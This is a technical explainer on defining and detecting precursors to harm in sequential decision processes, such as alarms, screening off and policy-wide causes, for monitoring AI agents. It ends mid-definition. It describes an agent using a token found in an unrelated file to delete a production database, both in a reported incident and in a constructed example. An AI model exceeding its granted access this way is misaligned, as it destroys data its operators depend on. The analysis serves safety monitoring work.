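# Probability-raising and causal definitions of a precursor to harm in sequential decision processes

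## What a precursor to harm is, and the two ways to define it

A precursor to harm is a state or event that comes before a bad outcome and has some bearing on whether it happens. Accident investigators have long used the word for things like leaking seals and stuck valves. It also suits any system that acts step by step, such as a robot, a chemical plant under automatic control or an AI agent working on a programming task. These systems pass through many intermediate states before anything goes wrong, so someone who can identify the dangerous ones has time to act.

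"Some bearing" can mean two things, though. It can mean that harm is more probable once an observer has seen the state, or that bringing the state about makes harm more probable and preventing the state makes harm less probable. Often both are true of the same state. When only the first is true, an alarm triggered by the state can give good warning of harm, but a rule that blocks the state prevents no harm.

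### States, policies and runs

The usual model for a system that acts in steps is the Markov decision process. *Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) defines it as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a function P(s, a, t) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state t. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Verification researchers, who prove properties of systems from mathematical models, call it a scheduler. A policy may depend on the whole history and may choose at random. It is memoryless if it depends only on the latest state. A run, or trajectory, is the complete sequence of states and actions in one episode.

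The harm event H is a specified bad outcome that each run either reaches or does not. A fixed policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain, in which only chance determines what happens next, so H has a definite probability.

A Markov state, called a full state here, is a description complete enough that, once it is known, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the future. The harm value V(s) of a full state s is the probability that harm follows from s under the given policy. People who monitor real agents almost never have full states. They have features, which are conditions that many full states share, such as "the agent has opened an administrator credential". The probability of harm given a feature is a weighted average of V(s) over the full states with that feature. The weights depend on how runs reach those states, and this dependence causes much of the difficulty with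 precursors.

### Observing a state and setting it

The conditional probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The probability of A given B is the share of runs with B in which A also happens. We can estimate it from a large enough set of recorded runs, without intervening in the system.

We cannot tell from such a number whether the precursor causes the harm. *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The air pressure in a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. Storms are far more probable on days when the mercury has fallen, so a sailor has good reason to watch it. But if somebody drains mercury out of the barometer on a fine day, the column falls and the chance of a storm stays the same. Holding the column up on a bad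 day would not change the chance of a storm either. The drop in pressure is a common cause of the falling mercury and the storm, and the barometer has no influence on the weather.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two situations by writing do(X) for an intervention, in which someone sets X from outside and lets the rest of the process run. P(storm | mercury falls) is high, but P(storm | do(mercury falls)) is the ordinary chance of a storm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an observed value gives information about its causes and their other effects, whereas an intervention overrides those causes. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, intervening on X means deleting only the arrows that point into X.

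### The two definitions

Let X be a state or feature that occurs before H. Then X is a **probability-raising precursor** of H if

P(H | X) > P(H | not X),

and X is an **interventional precursor** of H if

P(H | do(X)) > P(H | do(not X)).

Some authors compare P(H | X) with the overall probability P(H) instead. For probability-raising this makes no difference to the verdict, as Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, show in two lines. Write p for P(X). The overall probability is a weighted average,

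P(H) = p · P(H | X) + (1 − p) · P(H | not X),

and rearranging gives

P(H | X) − P(H) = (1 − p) · (P(H | X) − P(H | not X)).

When p is strictly between 0 and 1, the left side is positive exactly when the difference on the right is positive. Of the two gaps, the one measured against the overall rate is always smaller.

This shortcut does not work for interventions. Suppose an agent takes a step only when skipping it would cause harm, and skips it whenever taking it would cause harm. Its overall harm rate can be lower than both the rate when the step is forced and the rate when it is forbidden. An interventional claim must therefore state its contrast, meaning what happens instead of X. Skipping the step and stopping to ask a person are different contrasts, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same step.

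The requirement that X come before H matters more in the probability-raising definition than in the causal one. Probability-raising is symmetric, so if X raises the probability of H, then H raises the probability of X. A storm is evidence that the barometer fell earlier, just as the fall is evidence of a coming storm, and only their order in time identifies the fall as the precursor. The causal definition already has a direction, because intervening on a later event doesn't change an earlier one.

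Philosophers introduced probability-raising to define what a cause is. Earlier accounts required that an effect always follow its cause, which fits badly with causes like smoking, since many smokers never develop lung cancer. Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956), and independently Patrick Suppes (1970) required instead that a cause precede its effect and make it more probable. To exclude cases like the barometer, they also required that no earlier or simultaneous event screen off the candidate cause from the effect (once one knows that event, the candidate no longer changes the effect's probability). The bare inequality above is therefore weaker than what either of them meant by a cause. Causal modelling, a field Pearl did much to build, has largely replaced probability-raising as a theory of causation, but the bare inequality is still a sound definition of a warning sign.

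The interventional definition is harder to apply in practice. Frequencies in recorded runs are enough to estimate P(H | X), but estimating P(H | do(X)) requires either an experiment or assumptions about how the process works that cannot be fully checked against those frequencies. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, emphasizes the assumptions that underlie every causal conclusion.

Interventions are fairly easy to define in a decision process, where intervening on an action means overriding the policy at that step. Baier and colleagues mention an interventional formula from Dimitrova and colleagues, which compares the probability of the effect under schedulers that take an action with its probability under schedulers that do not. Baier and colleagues' own definition compares probabilities under the same scheduler and requires the inequality to hold for every scheduler, so the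 relation is a property of the process, however the agent chooses. This seems sensible for a system that is still being designed, but it is probably too strong for a single deployed agent. Under a policy that never deletes anything, no state can raise the probability of a deletion, so almost any warning sign of deletion would fail the definition. The definitions here are relative to the agent's actual policy, so a retrained agent has to be assessed again.

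### Two current examples from AI agents

Researchers apply both definitions to agents built on large language models, usually without calling them definitions of a precursor.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) take a probability-based approach in *SafetyDrift*. They collected 357 runs of an agent on 40 simulated office and programming tasks and labelled each step with one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", according to the data the agent had accessed, the tools it had used and whether its actions were reversible. From the transitions between levels, they computed the chance of a violation within the next five steps. They call a state a point of no return if this chance exceeds 85%. The "elevated" level meets this threshold in research and communication tasks, where the chance is 96.9%. In system administration and code debugging tasks, the chance does not exceed 5% at any level.

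Despite the name, the procedure doesn't test whether an agent could return. The 96.9% describes what happened in runs that reached the elevated level on their own, and nobody moved an agent into or out of that level to see what would follow. The pooled figures show how much this can matter. Across all task types, "mild" states had a 46.3% chance of violation within five steps, while "critical" states had only a 29.5% chance. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this inversion partly to the transition pattern and partly to the mix of tasks, since mild states were disproportionately common in the task types with the most violations. The mild label therefore partly indicates what kind of task the agent is doing.

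The same data show why H needs a time limit. All 100 research and communication runs ended in a violation. When harm is certain, no state can raise its probability, so the elevated level can only be a precursor to harm within a short time.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the interventional definition. It treats a finished run as a causal model, applies a do() operation to one step, and has the agent continue from there under the same policy, a procedure called replay. Because the agent acts partly at random, the method measures the shift in the distribution of outcomes over repeated continuations. Shah's motivation is that the agent usually decides on a harmful action at a different step from the one where it carries the action out, so a reader of the log who blames the last bad action will often blame the wrong step.

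### What engineers have meant by the word

Safety engineers used the term first, and they define it in different ways. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) gives three definitions. A US National Academy of Engineering workshop used the term only for an event or group of events that "must occur for an accident to occur" in the scenario under study. A dictionary defines it as something that precedes another thing and indicates its approach. Corcoran prefers to define it as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one. By this definition, he points out, every earlier case of a relief valve sticking open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a precursor of the 1979 accident, although those cases had only minor consequences.

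The dictionary sense is close to probability-raising. Corcoran's sense is closer to intervention, because he explains it by what would have happened had a few conditions been slightly different. The workshop's "must occur" is a third sense, in which the precursor is necessary for the harm. A similar formal condition appears in the survey by Baier and colleagues, where one class of causes must satisfy P(X | H) = 1, meaning that practically every run that ends in the effect has passed through the cause.

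If harm never happens without X, then P(H | not X) is zero, so X raises the probability of harm as long as harm sometimes happens and some runs lack X. But a state can make harm much more probable without being necessary for it, because much of the harm may happen without that state. Even if X is necessary in the sense that harm never occurs without it, preventing X may not prevent harm. For example, the mercury in a barometer might fall before every storm in a region, but holding the mercury up would not prevent any storms.

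*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004), another chapter in the same volume, uses the word differently again, treating precursors as signals to be judged by their rates of false positives and false negatives. Its main case is the heat-shield tiles of the space shuttle. Paté-Cornell's 1990 study took weakly bonded tiles as the precursor and estimated the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. A contractor later redid the analysis for NASA, using tiles lost in flight as the precursor. One tile had been lost in 68 flights, and the computed risk fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000.

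Paté-Cornell objects that the contractor picked a precursor with too few cases behind it. The weak bond plausibly qualifies as a precursor under both definitions. It is a sign that a tile may come off, and fixing it makes the loss less likely. Hardware has many precursors like this, which may be one reason engineers could leave the word loosely defined. An agent is a harder case because it chooses its actions in response to its situation. Many of its actions are therefore symptoms of that situation, much as the mercury is a symptom of the air pressure.

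### A coding agent that may delete a database

A constructed example makes the disagreement exact. A company has a coding agent that works through programming tasks, each with a credential that gives access to the systems it needs. The numbers are invented for the purpose:

- In 20% of tasks the credential supplied to the agent is broken. Call this U.
- The agent re-reads the error log (R) with probability 0.8 if the credential is broken and 0.1 if it works.
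- Later the agent opens an administrator credential (C), with probability 0.5 if its own credential is broken and 0.1 if it works. Given U or its absence, whether it has re-read the log makes no difference to this.
- After opening the administrator credential, the agent deletes the production database (H) with probability 0.4 if its own credential is broken and 0.1 if it works. Without the administrator credential it never deletes the database.

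The example resembles a reported incident. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies, ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database, according to the founder's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. The founder later confirmed that the data had been recovered, though Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* described the recovery as incomplete. The probabilities in the example are invented because they can't be estimated from a single incident.

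With a broken credential, the chance of a deletion is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. With a working one it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Overall,

P(H) = 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 4.8%.

Now take re-reading the error log as the candidate precursor. Over 10,000 tasks the expected counts are these:

| | Agent re-reads the log | Agent does not | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broken | 1,600 runs, 320 deletions | 400 runs, 80 deletions | 2,000 runs, 400 deletions |
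| Credential works | 800 runs, 8 deletions | 7,200 runs, 72 deletions | 8,000 runs, 80 deletions |
| Total | 2,400 runs, 328 deletions | 7,600 runs, 152 deletions | 10,000 runs, 480 deletions |
| Deletion rate | 13.7% | 2.0% | 4.8% |

So P(H | R) = 13.7% and P(H | not R) = 2.0%. Deletions are almost seven times as frequent after a re-read log, and re-reading comes before the deletion. R is a strong probability-raising precursor.

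To find the interventional verdict, suppose that the company changes the agent's software so that it re-reads the log in every task. The credential is still broken in 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks, and those tasks still produce 400 deletions. The other 8,000 still produce 80. The total is 480, or 4.8%. If the company forbids re-reading altogether, the count comes out at 480 again:

P(H | do(R)) = P(H | do(not R)) = 4.8%.

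R is no interventional precursor at all. The algebra shows where the difference went. In the process as it normally runs, the probability of any combination of the four events is a product with one factor for each,

P(U) · P(R | U) · P(C | U) · P(H | C, U).

Intervening on R removes the factor P(R | U), the only one that links R to another variable, and leaves the rest unchanged. Summing what remains over U and C gives a 4.8% probability of harm whether or not the agent re-reads the log. Observing R keeps P(R | U), so re-reading is evidence about the credential, which is broken in two thirds of the runs with a re-read log and one in twenty of the others. Re-reading does not change the risk in a given run. In terms of full states, a run with a broken credential has a harm value of 20% both just before and just after the agent re-reads the log.

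If a company forbade re-reading because of the 13.7%, it would lose as many databases as before, and it would no longer have the warning sign that used to come before 328 of every 480 deletions.

This result depends on the assumption that re-reading the log does not affect what the agent does about the administrator credential. In a real language-model agent, the log's text stays in the context from which the model produces its next action, and it might well push the agent towards or away from the credential. An experiment would be needed to find out whether it does.

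The necessity definition picks out a different event, opening the administrator credential, which by construction comes before every deletion. Re-reading the log doesn't qualify because 152 deletions happen without it. The broken credential explains the association between re-reading the log and deletions, but it doesn't qualify either, because 80 deletions happen when the credential works.

### The order of work

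For a candidate precursor in a real agent, it makes sense to begin with what recorded runs can settle and to leave the experiments for later:

1. Test whether the state raises the probability of harm, with the policy, the harm event and the time limit fixed in advance.
2. Look for common causes that could produce the association, and check whether they screen the state off from the harm.
3. Estimate from the recorded runs what forcing or forbidding the state would do. In the example this matters for the administrator credential too, which is a precursor under both definitions but with figures of different size.
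4. Where the records leave the answer open, intervene on the running agent and count what happens.
5. Compare the verdicts, and where they disagree, find out which feature of the process is responsible.
6. Choose the definition that fits the use, whether this is an alarm, a blocking rule, a training signal or the attribution of a failure to a step.

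## Testing whether a state raises the probability of harm

To test for probability-raising, an analyst splits the recorded runs into those with X and those without it and compares how often each group ends in harm. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends on four choices that the analyst should make before looking at the counts:

- X can be a full state or a feature. For a feature, P(H | X) can change with the mix of runs even if every harm value stays the same.
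- The claim can concern one policy or all of them. Recorded runs show only what happened under the policy that produced them, so a claim about every policy needs a model of the process.
- H can mean harm at any time in the run or harm within the next few steps. A short window misses slow harms, and a long one can make harm certain, as in the research tasks of *SafetyDrift*.
- X can mean that the run is in the state at step t, or that it visits the state at some point.

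The verification literature usually works with "visits at some point". With recorded runs, this choice can reverse the result of the test.

### Why late states look safe

Take a constructed case. Harm strikes with probability 2% at each of 20 steps and ends the run. Nothing the agent does changes the 2%. The probability of harm is then

P(H) = 1 − 0.98^20 = 33.2%.

After step 10, half of the runs that are still going pass through a state X, which has no effect on anything. Ten steps remain, so

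P(H | X) = 1 − 0.98^10 = 18.3%.

Judged by these two numbers, X nearly halves the risk. The expected counts for 10,000 runs, rounded to whole runs, show where the gap comes from:

| | Runs | Runs that end in harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm strikes in steps 1 to 10 | 1,829 | 1,829 | 100% |
| No harm by step 10, run visits X | 4,085 | 747 | 18.3% |
| No harm by step 10, run does not visit X | 4,085 | 747 | 18.3% |
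| All runs | 10,000 | 3,324 | 33.2% |

The 1,829 runs that end early cannot visit X, so they all fall into the group that never visited it and raise that group's harm rate to 43.6%. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a patient must survive until treatment starts to count as treated.

The same bias can hide a real danger. Suppose X doubles the risk to 4% per step for the rest of the run. Runs that visit X then end in harm 33.5% of the time. The overall rate rises to 39.5%, and the rate among runs without X stays at 43.6%, so X still looks protective.

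The remedy is to compare only runs that are still unharmed at the same step:

P(H | X at t, no harm before t) > P(H | not X at t, no harm before t).

In the harmless version of the example, this gives a probability of harm of 18.3% on both sides, and in the dangerous version 33.5% against 18.3%. If runs visit X at many different steps, the analyst makes the comparison at each step and averages the differences, for instance weighting them by number of visits. Measuring harm over a fixed window also helps. In the harmless version, the chance of harm within the next five steps is 9.6% from any point with at least five steps left, so X looks neutral even compared with the start of the run.

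A different error is to count visits to a state after the harm has occurred. For example, an agent that has just deleted a database may well re-read the error log to find out what went wrong. Counting that visit makes reading the log look like a precursor to the deletion, even though it happened afterwards. When runs continue after the harm, the analyst should count only the visits before it.

The coding example from the previous section avoids both problems. In each task, any re-reading of the log happens before a deletion is possible. Every run has the same opportunity, so it is fair to compare 13.7% with 2.0% directly.

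### The four counts

Every run falls into one of four groups, which statisticians name as they would name the results of a medical test. For re-reading the log (R), the groups are these:

| | Deletion | No deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent re-reads the log | 328 (true positives, tp) | 2,072 (false positives, fp) |
| Agent does not | 152 (false negatives, fn) | 7,448 (true negatives, tn) |

The probability-raising inequality P(H | X) > P(H | not X) says that

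tp / (tp + fp) > fn / (fn + tn).

Multiplying out and cancelling the common term tp · fn leaves

tp · tn > fp · fn.

Since comparing P(H | X) with P(H) always gives the same verdict, the product form covers that version of the test too.

It also shows that probability-raising is symmetric, because exchanging X and H only swaps fp and fn. In the example, a deletion raises the probability that the agent had earlier re-read the log from 24% to 68%.

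The counts must also be large enough. With 10,000 runs, the difference between 13.7% and 2.0% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. With 100 runs, the analyst would expect about three deletions among 24 runs with a re-read log and one or two among the other 76. The margin would then be roughly 14 points, which is larger than the 11.7-point difference. Paté-Cornell made the same kind of complaint about the shuttle study that relied on a single lost tile.

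Agent logs make the problem worse because they contain so many candidate features. An analyst who tests 200 irrelevant features, each at 95% confidence, should expect about five to appear to raise the probability of harm by chance. Retesting the selected features on fresh runs removes most of these false positives.

### Strict and global causes

The test so far has concerned one policy. In the *Foundations* paper, Baier and colleagues define probability-raising for a whole decision process, with a condition that must hold under every policy. They assume that a run ends when it reaches harm. A set K of non-harm states can qualify as a precursor in two ways.

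K is a **global probability-raising cause** if, for every policy under which runs reach K with positive probability,

P(H | the run reaches K) > P(H).

K is a **strict probability-raising cause** if the inequality holds for each state separately. For every state c in K, and every policy under which c can be the first state of K that a run reaches,

P(H | c is the first state of K that the run reaches) > P(H).

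In both cases, each state in K must be reachable from the start without passing through another state in K. This keeps redundant states out of K without changing which harmful runs K covers.

Every strict cause is also a global one, because the probability of harm after reaching K is a weighted average of the probabilities for its separate states. If each of them exceeds P(H), so does the average. For a set with a single state the definitions coincide. The converse fails for larger sets, as Baier, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *On probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes*, show with a small Markov chain. From the start, a run goes to c1 with probability 1/3, to c2 with probability 1/3, straight to harm with probability 1/12, and otherwise to safety. State c1 always leads to harm, and c2 leads to harm with probability 1/4. Then

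P(H) = 1/3 + 1/3 · 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/2,

P(H | c1 or c2) = (1/3 + 1/12) / (2/3) = 5/8.

The set {c1, c2} passes the global test because the probability of harm is 5/8 after a run reaches the set, compared with 1/2 at the start. It fails the strict test because the probability of harm after c2 is only 1/4, which is lower than at the start. c2 passes the global test only when grouped with c1.

This is often true of features of real agents. The feature "re-reading the log" covers some full states with a harm value of 20% (broken credential) and others with a harm value of 1% (working credential). Under the coding agent's actual policy, it therefore passes the global test, with 13.7% against 4.8%, but fails the strict one. A third of its alarms come from runs that are safer than average.

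Baier and colleagues recommend global causes for monitors that cannot tell certain states apart and so must treat them as one set. They also suggest global causes where only some states are eligible, for example when several agents share a system and the question is whose decisions might lead to harm. They recommend strict causes for finding which states to avoid to make harm less likely.

That last recommendation needs care. The full state "broken credential, log re-read" passes the strict test under the agent's policy, but forbidding the agent to re-read the log would not prevent any deletions. Whether avoiding a state reduces harm depends on where the run goes instead, and the strict condition compares the probability of harm from that state only with the probability at the start. Apart from the rule about redundant states, a strict cause in a Markov chain is what the computer scientist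 Samantha Kleinberg calls a prima facie cause, one that has not yet passed a test for spuriousness.

### Policies with memory and policies that randomise

A condition on every policy covers infinitely many cases. It is not enough to check only the simplest policies, those that are memoryless and always choose the same action in the same state. The *Foundations* paper shows this with two small counterexamples.

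In the first, a run either ends safely at once or reaches a state s, each with probability 1/2. At s, the agent chooses between two actions. The risky action leads to harm with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a state c, from which the run always returns straight to s. The cautious action leads to harm with probability 1/4 and otherwise to safety. Under any memoryless policy that can reach c, c has the same harm value as s, and the start has half that value. So c raises the probability of harm under every such policy.

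Now let the agent take the risky action on its first visit to s and the cautious action on its second. Then

P(H) = 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/4 = 5/16,

P(H | c) = 1/4.

Under this policy, when a run reaches c, the agent has already taken its one risky action without causing harm and will act carefully next. Reaching c lowers the probability of harm, so c is not a cause.

The second counterexample needs a policy that randomises. At the start the agent chooses between two actions, a and b. Action a leads to certain harm without passing through c. Action b leads to c with probability 1/2 and otherwise to safety, and from c harm follows with probability 1/2. An agent that always chooses a never reaches c, so that policy doesn't count. An agent that always chooses b has P(H) = 1/4 and P(H | c) = 1/2, and the condition holds. But an agent that tosses a fair coin between a and b has

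P(H) = 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 5/8,

and P(H | c) is still 1/2. For this agent, c is a good sign because it shows that the coin did not select a.

Agents built on language models choose each action based on everything in their context, so their choices can depend on earlier events that a short description of the current state leaves out. They also usually sample their actions at random. A test that covers only deterministic, memoryless policies would therefore miss the kind of policy these agents follow.

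### Checking every policy at once

The two counterexamples suggest what the worst case looks like. To refute c, a policy should be as harmful as possible before the run reaches c and as harmless as possible afterwards. Baier and colleagues turn this into a check for a single state c:

1. Compute w, the lowest probability of harm from c that any policy can achieve.
2. Change the model so that c has a single action, which leads to harm with probability w and otherwise to safety.
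3. Compute q, the highest probability of harm from the start that any policy can achieve in the changed model.
4. If q is smaller than w, then c is a cause. If q is larger than w, it is not.
5. If q equals w, delete every action that does not achieve the maximum. If a run can still reach c, then c is not a cause. If no run can reach it any more, c is a cause.

When q is smaller than w, harm is less likely from the start than from c, even under the most harmful policy. Randomisation matters when q is larger than w, because the most harmful policy might never visit c and so might not count. The agent can instead follow that policy most of the time and, with a small probability, follow one that does reach c. This mixture reaches c, and its overall probability of harm is still above w.

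State c fails the check in both examples, which is the right answer. In the memory example, w is 1/4 and q is 5/16. In the coin example, w is 1/2 and q is 1, because action a always leads to harm.

Each step uses standard calculations that run in time polynomial in the size of the model. Applying the check to each state in turn shows whether a set is a strict cause. It also shows whether harm has any cause, because every global cause contains at least one state that is a cause by itself. If every state before the end of the run has the same harm value, no cause exists.

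Global causes are harder to verify. Baier and colleagues place the problem in the class coNP, which means that every negative answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Their earlier conference paper had a weaker bound. Nobody has shown that a fast method is impossible, but the quadratic inequalities involved are of a type that is hard to solve in general. A policy that refutes a global cause only has to remember whether the run has already reached K. If the policy is fixed, the process is a Markov chain, and checking either kind of cause only requires computing a few probabilities.

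The bigger difficulty is that few states pass the test. If the coding agent could always decide not to delete anything, w would be zero for every state before the deletion, and none of those states could be a cause. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is strong and that harm often has no cause under it. They suggest restricting the policies by a rule such as "take this action on every third visit to s", which one can build into the model as a small automaton. An analyst who knows from the logs which actions the agent took can use the same method to study only the policies consistent with those actions.

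### Comparing actions instead of states

The strict and global definitions compare probabilities under the same policy, so they don't directly show whether the agent should have taken a different action.

Baier and colleagues handle this by changing the model. To test whether taking action a in state s raises the probability of harm compared with never taking it there, they make two copies of the process. In one copy, a is the only action available in s, and in the other, every action except a is available there. A new starting state leads to each copy of s with probability 1/2. Action a raises the probability of harm if, under every policy for the combined model, the copy of s that allows only a satisfies the strict condition.

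The overall probability of harm in the combined model is the average of the probabilities in the two copies. The probability in the copy with a is above this average exactly when it is higher than the probability in the other copy, so the old test now compares actions. In their example, the probability of harm is 1/4 in the copy with a and 1/8 overall, so it is zero in the copy without a.

The coin toss at the start determines whether the agent takes action a, regardless of any reason the agent might have had for choosing it, like random assignment in an experiment. The comparison is therefore interventional, though it uses probability-raising tools, and it requires a full model of the process.

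The comparison is also demanding because a policy may behave differently in the two copies. The condition holds for every policy only if the lowest achievable probability of harm with action a exceeds the highest achievable probability without it. The construction works only when a run can visit s at most once. In a loop, the agent might take a on one visit and a different action on the next, which the two copies could not represent.

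### Alarms that cover every harmful run

A probability-raising cause may miss most of the harm. For a monitor it can be more natural to begin with coverage, as Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic causes in Markov chains*, do. They choose a threshold p and define a p-cause as a set of beginnings of runs with these properties:

- after each beginning in the set, the probability of harm is at least p;
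- almost every run that ends in harm starts with one of these beginnings;
- no beginning in the set is an extension of another, so the alarm sounds at most once per run.

If the alarm threshold p is larger than the overall probability of harm, every alarm means that the risk has risen since the start. A smaller p could trigger the alarm before the system has done anything. If p is close to 1, the alarm may come too late to help. Baier and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for more serious harms, such as a drone crash.

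The earliest possible p-cause raises the alarm the first time the run reaches a state with a harm value of at least p. A later alarm may be preferable if the cost of running the system or responding to the alarm varies from state to state. Much of the paper deals with finding the p-cause with the lowest cost under different definitions of cost.

Suppose that a monitor for the coding agent can detect whether the credential works, and that the threshold p is 8%. When the agent receives a broken credential, the harm value rises to 20% and the monitor raises an alarm. When the credential works, the harm value reaches the threshold only if the agent opens the administrator credential, which raises it to 10%. Over 10,000 tasks, the monitor raises 2,000 + 800 = 2,800 alarms, and all 480 deletions follow an alarm.

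With p at 15%, the 800 later alarms disappear, and the 80 deletions with a working credential trigger the alarm only when they happen. They still count as covered, because the definition accepts a beginning that ends in the harmful state itself, where the probability of harm is 1. This is why a p-cause exists for every threshold, although a probability-raising cause may not exist, and why full coverage does not guarantee any warning time.

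A p-cause also differs from a probability-raising cause in that it is defined on a Markov chain, so it assumes one fixed policy. This suits a deployed agent, but estimating harm values for full states is much harder than counting runs with a feature.

### Precision, recall and related measures

A state can raise the probability of harm and still be a poor warning sign, either because most alarms are false or because most harm comes without an alarm. Baier and colleagues therefore treat a cause as a yes-or-no predictor and borrow four measures from statistics:

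- Precision is the share of runs with X that end in harm, tp / (tp + fp). It is the same number as P(H | X).
- Recall is the share of harmful runs that had X first, tp / (tp + fn), or P(X | H).
- The coverage ratio, tp / fn, compares harmful runs with X to harmful runs without it. It contains the same information as recall on a different scale.
- The f-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn). It is high only if both are high.

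In the coding example, the broken credential, the re-read log and the administrator credential have these values:

| Candidate | Runs with it | Deletions among them | Precision | Recall | Coverage ratio | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broken | 2,000 | 400 | 20.0% | 83.3% | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| Agent re-reads the log | 2,400 | 328 | 13.7% | 68.3% | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| Agent opens the administrator credential | 1,800 | 480 | 26.7% | 100% | infinite | 0.42 |

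An alarm on the re-read log would catch about two thirds of deletions, and about six of every seven alarms would be false. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much work a false alarm causes. If it takes only a few seconds of an engineer's attention, that is minor compared with losing a database.

Opening the administrator credential scores better than re-reading the log on every measure, but the measures ignore timing. An alarm one step before the deletion scores as well as an alarm twenty steps before it. The agent re-reads the log first, so that weaker sign may leave more time to respond.

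The measures also don't distinguish a symptom of danger, such as re-reading the log, from a source of it. In their survey, Baier and colleagues warn that taking probabilities at face value often gives counterintuitive results because of hidden correlations with other events.

When a process's policy is unknown, the *Foundations* paper rates a cause by its worst recall, coverage ratio or f-score over all policies. Computing these worst-case values for a given cause takes polynomial time, as does finding the strict cause with the highest worst-case recall. Finding the global cause with the highest worst-case recall is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. The worst case can be uninformative, because the worst-case recall and f-score are both zero if even one policy can produce harm without ever visiting the cause.

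### Averaging over policies

*Formal Quality Measures for Predictors in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Klüppelholz and colleagues, 2025) proposes averaging over policies instead of taking the worst case. A memoryless policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The possible lists form a geometric body, and the paper averages a measure such as the f-score over this body, giving equal weight to equal volumes. This average is usually too hard to compute exactly, but one can estimate it by drawing policies at random and averaging their scores.

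They illustrate this with a network that sends a message through node A with probability 2/3 and through node B with probability 1/3. A loses the message with probability between 1/4 and 1/2, and B with probability between 1/2 and 1. The "policy" here represents uncertainty about the true values within these ranges. As predictors of a lost message, A has an average f-score of about 0.43 and B about 0.60.

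The same paper introduces the **causal volume** of a predictor, which is the share of memoryless policies under which the predictor raises the probability of harm. Causal volume has a strict and a global version, corresponding to the two kinds of cause, and the two versions are equal for a single state. B has a causal volume of 1 because it raises the probability of a loss under every policy except the one that makes both nodes lose exactly half their messages, and a single policy has zero volume.

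The causal volume of A is 0. Every message goes through either A or B, and A never loses a larger share than B, so passing through A never raises the probability of a loss. Yet A has an f-score of 0.43. The f-score leaves out true negatives, so it can be fairly high even for a predictor that lowers the probability of harm. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which the paper also discusses, avoids this problem. Its numerator is tp · tn − fp · fn, so it is positive exactly when the predictor raises the probability of harm. For the re-read log, the coefficient is 0.23.

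Causal volume distinguishes the two counterexamples in the *Foundations* paper. In the coin example, c raises the probability of harm as long as the agent chooses action a less than a third of the time, so its causal volume is 1/3. In the memory example, the causal volume is 1 because c fails to raise the probability of harm only under policies with memory, which the average leaves out. A state with a causal volume of 1 may therefore not raise the probability of harm when the agent remembers its past actions.

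Computing causal volumes exactly is also hard in general, and the paper again recommends random sampling. It is easier to decide whether a predictor raises the probability of harm under some policy. This takes polynomial time for the strict version, while the global version is in NP, which means a positive answer has a short proof.

Equal weights are reasonable when nobody knows how a system will behave, as with the network. They suit a trained agent less well, because training makes some policies much more likely than others, and no developer would deploy most of the policies in the average. Once an agent is running, the four counts from its own runs are better evidence about its warning signs than an average over possible policies.

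## Screening off and common causes in agent trajectories

A state that passes the test for probability-raising may owe its association with harm to something earlier. To find out, an analyst splits the runs by the suspected earlier factor and repeats the comparison within each group. In the coding example, the suspect behind the re-read log (R) is the broken credential (U). The deletion rate is 20% with a broken credential and 1% with a working one, whether or not the agent re-reads the log, so the gap between 13.7% and 2.0% disappears within each group. Reichenbach's term for this is screening off. Z screens off X from H if

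P(H | X and Z) = P(H | Z),

so that among runs with Z, X carries no further information about harm. To account for the whole association, the absence of Z must screen off X from H too, as the working credential does here.

Reichenbach required this of any common cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The common cause must also make both effects more probable, and its own probability must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Together these conditions guarantee that the two effects are associated, and a short calculation gives the size of the association:

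P(R and H) − P(R) · P(H)
= P(U) · P(not U) · [P(R | U) − P(R | not U)] · [P(H | U) − P(H | not U)]
= 0.2 · 0.8 · 0.7 · 0.19 = 0.0213.

Re-reading and deletion occur together in 328 of 10,000 runs, compared with about 115 if they were independent. The credential accounts for the whole surplus of 213. A factor produces no surplus if it never varies or doesn't influence one of the two events, so an analyst can ignore such factors.

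Splitting the runs by the wrong factor does not remove the association between re-reading the log and deletion. Among runs in which the agent opens the administrator credential (C), a deletion follows in 37.3% of those where it re-read the log and 16.5% of those where it did not. An analyst with data on C but not U might conclude that re-reading the log is dangerous.

### Suppes's test for spurious causes

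Exact equality almost never appears in a finite set of runs, so a practical test needs a tolerance. Suppes's version has one, written ε. As Kleinberg and Mishra (2012), in *The Temporal Logic of Causal Structures*, present it, a candidate X is an ε-spurious cause of H if there is some earlier event D such that

- X and D sometimes occur together;
- P(H | X and D) differs from P(H | D) by less than ε;
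- P(H | X and D) is at least as high as P(H | X).

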